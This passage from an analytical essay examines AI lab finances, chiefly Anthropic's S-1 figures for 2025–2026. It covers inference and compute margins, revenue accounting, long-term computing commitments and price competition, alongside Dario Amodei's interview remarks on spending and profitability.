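Part of the cost of the next model is therefore the cost of keeping existing customers. This is compatible with the per-model account. If a lab could keep its customers by spending the same amount on each new model, g would be 1 and the company would be as profitable as its models. But no lab can safely bring g down to 1 while its competitors keep spending more on each new model.

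Amodei expects all the labs to slow their spending growth eventually. He told Patel that AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year, but that the economy can't support threefold annual growth in computing indefinitely. Once that growth slows, labs would spend roughly the same amount on each new model and make a profit.

Patel doubted that the profit would last, because a lab can charge well above cost only while its model is better than the alternatives, so its margin seems to depend on continued rapid progress. Amodei answered that high entry costs would limit the industry to three or four companies, as in cloud computing, and that this would keep margins above zero. He also thinks that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do. But he allowed that if AI systems become able to build new AI models, that ability could spread through the economy and remove the barrier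 to entry.

### Profit as a forecast of demand

Amodei gave Patel a second explanation for losses. A lab has to reserve data centres a year or two before it uses them, so it decides how much computing to buy before it knows how much customers will want. Whatever customers don't use goes to training.

In Amodei's example, a lab buys $100 billion of computing for a year. It spends half on serving customers, which brings in $150 billion of revenue, and half on training, leaving a profit of $50 billion. The table, in billions of dollars, adds cases with lower and higher demand.

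| Computing used for customers | Computing left for training | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 90 | −10 |
| 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 180 | 80 |

The lab makes a profit when training's share of computing is smaller than the lab's inference margin, which is about 67% here. At a 40% margin, a lab that split its computing evenly between training and inference would bring in only $83 billion and lose $17 billion. The example leaves out staff and other costs, so a real lab would need a higher margin or a smaller share for training.

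On this account, a profitable year isn't always good news for a lab, because it may mean that customers wanted more than the lab expected and research got less computing than planned. Patel asked whether Anthropic's forecast of a profit in 2028 meant that it was deliberately buying too little computing. Amodei said no, explaining that demand was hard to predict and that Anthropic could be profitable as early as 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. According to Nolan, Anthropic reported an operating profit that year before returning to a loss in the third quarter.

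Patel also questioned the even split, arguing that if AI is advancing as quickly as Amodei believes, a lab should put more than half of its computing into research and accept the loss. Amodei replied that the returns diminish. Raising training spending from $50 billion to $70 billion makes it only 1.4 times as large, and the extra $20 billion might do more good spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. He said the best share was unlikely to be close to 5% or 95%, but did not claim that it was exactly half.

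Overestimating demand can bankrupt an AI company, not just give it one bad year. Anthropic began 2026 with revenue of about $10 billion a year. If revenue kept growing tenfold each year, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of computing to match. But if revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". If revenue grew fivefold each year, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the annual computing bill.

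Amodei said that Anthropic had therefore bought enough compute for strong growth, but not for another tenfold increase every year. He argued that its business customers were less fickle than consumers and that its better margins gave it more room for error. He suggested that some competitors had not thought through the risks they were taking.

Long-term purchases also make it less likely that a lab could become profitable by stopping training. The lab would still have to pay for the computing it had committed to, and could offset that cost only by finding more customers or selling the spare capacity. Anthropic's own commitments had reached roughly $800 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

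## Anthropic's filed accounts and outside estimates of what serving models costs

When Amodei gave his interviews, outsiders could compare his account only with leaks. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later to add the third quarter. These figures deserve more trust than leaked ones because a company can be liable to investors for false statements in an S-1. However, the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy, and Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the accounts for the first nine months of 2026 are unaudited.

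The leaks were fairly accurate. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a June reconstruction from public reports, gave first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion and a projected first operating profit in the second quarter. In its filing, Anthropic reported first-quarter revenue of $4.73 billion and a second-quarter profit of $974 million. The filing's most useful addition was a separate figure for the cost of serving customers, which lets readers estimate an inference margin from filed accounts.

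### Revenue and computing costs

The table is in billions of dollars and uses filed figures collected in Sacra's *Anthropic* and Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Some entries for October 2025 to June 2026 were calculated by subtracting one filed total from another or by dividing revenue by compute efficiency, which is Anthropic's measure of revenue per dollar of computing and infrastructure expense.

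| Period | Revenue | Compute expense | Compute expense per dollar of revenue | Compute efficiency | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | 2.55 | 4.38 | $1.72 | 0.58 | n/a |
| October–December 2025 | 2.04 | 2.96 | $1.45 | 0.69 | n/a |
| January–March 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | $0.72 | 1.40 | −1.67 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | $0.48 | 2.08 | 0.97 |
| July–September 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $0.58 | 1.72 | −0.57 |

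Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.59 billion, about half the $9–10 billion that Amodei gave Patel. He was probably using an annualised rate, which multiplies a recent month's revenue by 12. Sacra puts that rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025.

Anthropic's computing costs exceeded its revenue throughout 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 they were less than half of revenue, and the company made an operating profit. The improvement partly reversed in the third quarter, when revenue rose 47% but computing costs rose 78%.

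Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to two items. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity it reserves years ahead, and it recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan reports that the adjusted operating margin, which excludes those charges and share-based pay, was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter.

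Unlike the donation charges, the short-term computing may be related to the cost of running models. If compute efficiency had stayed at 2.08, Anthropic would have needed $8.2 billion of computing to generate its third-quarter revenue, $1.7 billion less than it spent. If higher short-term prices explain that whole difference, the company paid $5.0 billion for capacity that would have cost $3.3 billion under longer contracts, a premium of about 50%.

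The true premium may be smaller, because compute efficiency also falls when a lab does more research or cuts its prices. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without those reductions, compute efficiency would have been 1.78, so they account for about a sixth of the decline.

### Why the net loss says little about inference

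Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but its operating loss was $693 million. Most of the difference came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and Anthropic records the increase as a loss.

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion through notes that lenders can convert into shares, and those shares triple in value. The notes are now worth $30 billion, so the company reports a $20 billion loss even though it has paid no one. Something similar happened at Anthropic, whose valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May.

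Sacra's figures imply that changes in the value of notes and similar instruments made up about $72 billion of the first-half net loss. If serving customers had cost Anthropic nothing, it would still have lost about $78 billion. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, according to Tully. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a nine-month loss of $104 billion, which likewise includes $94 billion in accounting charges.

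### The 85% inference margin

许 reports in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* that SemiAnalysis, in a discussion on 27 October, put Anthropic's inference margin at 85%, its compute margin at 41% and its incremental margin at nearly 90%. The incremental margin is the share of each additional dollar of revenue left after the additional cost of earning it. 许 describes all three as SemiAnalysis's own measures.

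The 85% appears to come from figures Anthropic disclosed for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the cost of revenue for serving customers was $2.4 billion. Revenue was $16.29 billion, so serving took 14.7% of it and left 85.3%.

Kahn also says this cost was 135% higher than a year earlier, which puts it at about $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue was then $1.16 billion, for a margin of about 12%. Over the following year, revenue rose by $15.1 billion and the serving cost by $1.4 billion, so Anthropic kept about 91 cents of each additional dollar of revenue after serving costs, close to SemiAnalysis's figure for incremental margin.

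A rise from 12% to 85% in one year is large enough to question. SemiAnalysis attributes it to an increase in annual revenue per megawatt of inference computing, from about $16 million to more than $60 million, which it credits to newer hardware, better software and more capable models. If a megawatt costs the same to run, that increase is enough to raise a 40% margin to 84%. Anthropic had expected a 40% gross margin for 2025, so the two estimates are consistent if both count costs in the same way.

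The main doubt is which costs Anthropic includes in the $2.4 billion. It could record computing for free users as marketing, as Sevilla and colleagues suspect OpenAI does. In 2025, OpenAI spent nearly nine-tenths as much on serving free users as on serving paying users. If Anthropic spent in the same proportion and the $2.4 billion left out all computing for free users, its margin on all users would be about 72%. The real effect is probably smaller, since Anthropic sells mostly to businesses.

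Anthropic also has to divide its computing costs between serving customers and research, and a lab that wanted to show a high inference margin could assign more of them to research. The total is harder to dispute, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts it at $8.945 billion for the first half. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports an estimate that less than a third went to serving customers. If serving took a full third, it would have cost about $3 billion, and the inference margin would still have been 82%.

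### How the estimates fit together

The table shows how much the measures differ for the same company. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the third-quarter serving cost assumes the 85% margin still held.

| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Serving customers | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| All other computing | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Inference margin | 85% | 85% (assumed) |
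| Compute margin | 45% | 42% |
| Operating margin | −4% | −3% |

On that assumption, about three-quarters of computing in the third quarter went to training, research and other uses besides serving paying customers. The inference margin may have fallen, because some of the costly short-term computing probably served customers. If serving had cost $5 billion, twice the amount in the table, the margin would have been about 70%. At either cost, Anthropic earned far more from customers than it spent running models for them.

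SemiAnalysis's 41% compute margin is closest to Anthropic's third-quarter figure, but the discussion took place six days before the company filed its accounts for that quarter. The analysts may have used their own estimate or a slightly different definition.

Before the S-1 became public, PitchBook (2026), which collects data on private companies, estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. It based the estimate on computing data, and the result looks much more like a compute margin than an inference margin. A 44% compute margin means spending 56 cents on computing per dollar of revenue, while Anthropic actually spent 48 cents that quarter, for a margin of 52%. PitchBook therefore somewhat overestimated total computing costs, but most of the gap between 44% and 85% probably exists because the two estimates count different costs.

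A lab has to recoup the computing cost of developing a model quickly, because customers soon move to its successor. A SemiAnalysis analyst calculated that about 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released after April, 许 reports.

### What Anthropic counts as revenue

Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026). These companies also sell computing to Anthropic and charge a fee on marketplace sales. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, an AI lab can report either $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, or $80 of revenue. If Anthropic uses the first method and OpenAI the second, a direct comparison overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's.

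The choice of method has little effect on the inference margin. If half of Anthropic's first-half revenue carried a 20% fee that it recorded as a selling expense, subtracting the fees from revenue instead would reduce revenue to about $14.7 billion and the margin from 85% to 84%. The operating loss would not change, because it already includes the fees.

Some of Anthropic's revenue may not last. The company said 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policies or commercial terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, more than its operating loss of $1.26 billion over the same period. Fried reports that some outside experts suspect much of this use was distillation, in which a developer queries a model at scale to train another one. If Anthropic blocked all these customers, it would lose their revenue but save only the much smaller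 cost of serving them.

According to Sacra, Anthropic's filed accounts show that flat subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 21% of revenue, about twice the share SemiAnalysis had estimated. If subscriptions use 40% of the inference computing, roughly as SemiAnalysis thought, they earn about two-fifths as much revenue per unit of computing as the rest of the business, rather than the one-sixth implied by SemiAnalysis's revenue estimate.

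Subscriptions may even be quite profitable as a group. Kahn reports that customers who pay by usage brought in $13.1 billion in the first half, which leaves about $3.2 billion for subscriptions. If subscribers account for 40% of the $2.4 billion serving cost, serving them cost just under $1 billion, for a margin of about 70%. This is only a rough guide because it combines a filed cost with an outsider's estimate of use. It supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic was not losing money on subscriptions, although he was speaking a year earlier, when the company's margins were much lower.

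### Long-term computing commitments

Anthropic has promised to buy far more computing than it uses today. Published totals differ because they cover different contracts and dates:

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Cloud computing purchases in the original S-1, according to Kahn |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for computing services and leased equipment, according to Tully |
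| As much as $750 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases, according to Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase and lease commitments in the November amendment |

Mowshowitz's total of roughly $800 billion, based on the original filing, presumably counts more of the agreements than Kahn's. The November total includes short-term contracts, leases that have not begun and deals signed after September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion in estimated computing payments outside that total.

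These are commitments to future spending, so they aren't part of the cost of serving customers today. About $447.5 billion falls due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September, and nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. If Anthropic spends $69.8 billion on computing over those 12 months, it will need about $120 billion of revenue to match its third-quarter compute efficiency, compared with the $68 billion it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

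Customers have made much smaller commitments to Anthropic. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue yet to come, and many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. By contrast, Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion in contracts he examined. Kahn says the company is offering discounts to businesses that agree to minimum spending over several years, which reduces the risk but also lowers the price per token.

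SemiAnalysis considers Anthropic's commitments manageable. Its analyst Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros put them at about $500 billion against annualised revenue of $80 billion, a ratio of about 6 to 1. He said OpenAI had once committed to $1.4 trillion with annualised revenue of $20 billion, or 70 to 1. The November total raises Anthropic's ratio to about 11 to 1, still much lower than OpenAI's was. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what it owes over the next year.

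Anthropic's deals with SpaceX could cost up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can end them with 90 days' notice. That protects Anthropic if demand falls, but SpaceX could also withdraw the capacity while customers still need it. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that SpaceX could give notice on one agreement as early as January 2027, before much of the replacement capacity arrives. Another $213.8 billion of arrangements depend on suppliers' financing, facilities or approvals, or let one side withdraw. If capacity arrives late, Anthropic may have to keep buying expensive short-term computing.

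### Price competition

A high margin gives competitors room to charge less. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* describes how this happened at Rippling, which makes personnel software. In May 2026, Anthropic's models handled 57% of the coding work done by Rippling's engineers and OpenAI's handled 16%, but OpenAI's models have since overtaken Anthropic's as OpenAI undercut Anthropic on price. Rippling's experience doesn't establish a market-wide trend, and Anthropic's revenue was still growing quickly in the third quarter.

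If Anthropic had cut all its prices by 20% and usage had stayed the same, an inference margin that started at 85% would have fallen only to 81%. But third-quarter revenue would have been $3.4 billion lower with the same costs, so the operating loss would have grown from $0.6 billion to about $4 billion. A price war could therefore seriously damage Anthropic's finances long before individual requests became unprofitable.

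Customers might use the models more if prices fell. After a 20% cut, usage would have to rise by about 31% to restore the previous profit on serving customers. If Anthropic had to buy the computing for the additional use at a 50% premium, serving that use would cost about 28% of the reduced price, and usage would have to rise by about 35%.

许 reports that SemiAnalysis's analysts think OpenAI is in the weaker position. They argue that if OpenAI can't regain the lead in model quality, it may have to compete on price for a long time. Some participants replied that OpenAI would benefit from its sales force, its long-term contracts and customers' habit of using several models. That habit also makes it easier for Anthropic's customers to leave when a competitor offers a similar model for less.
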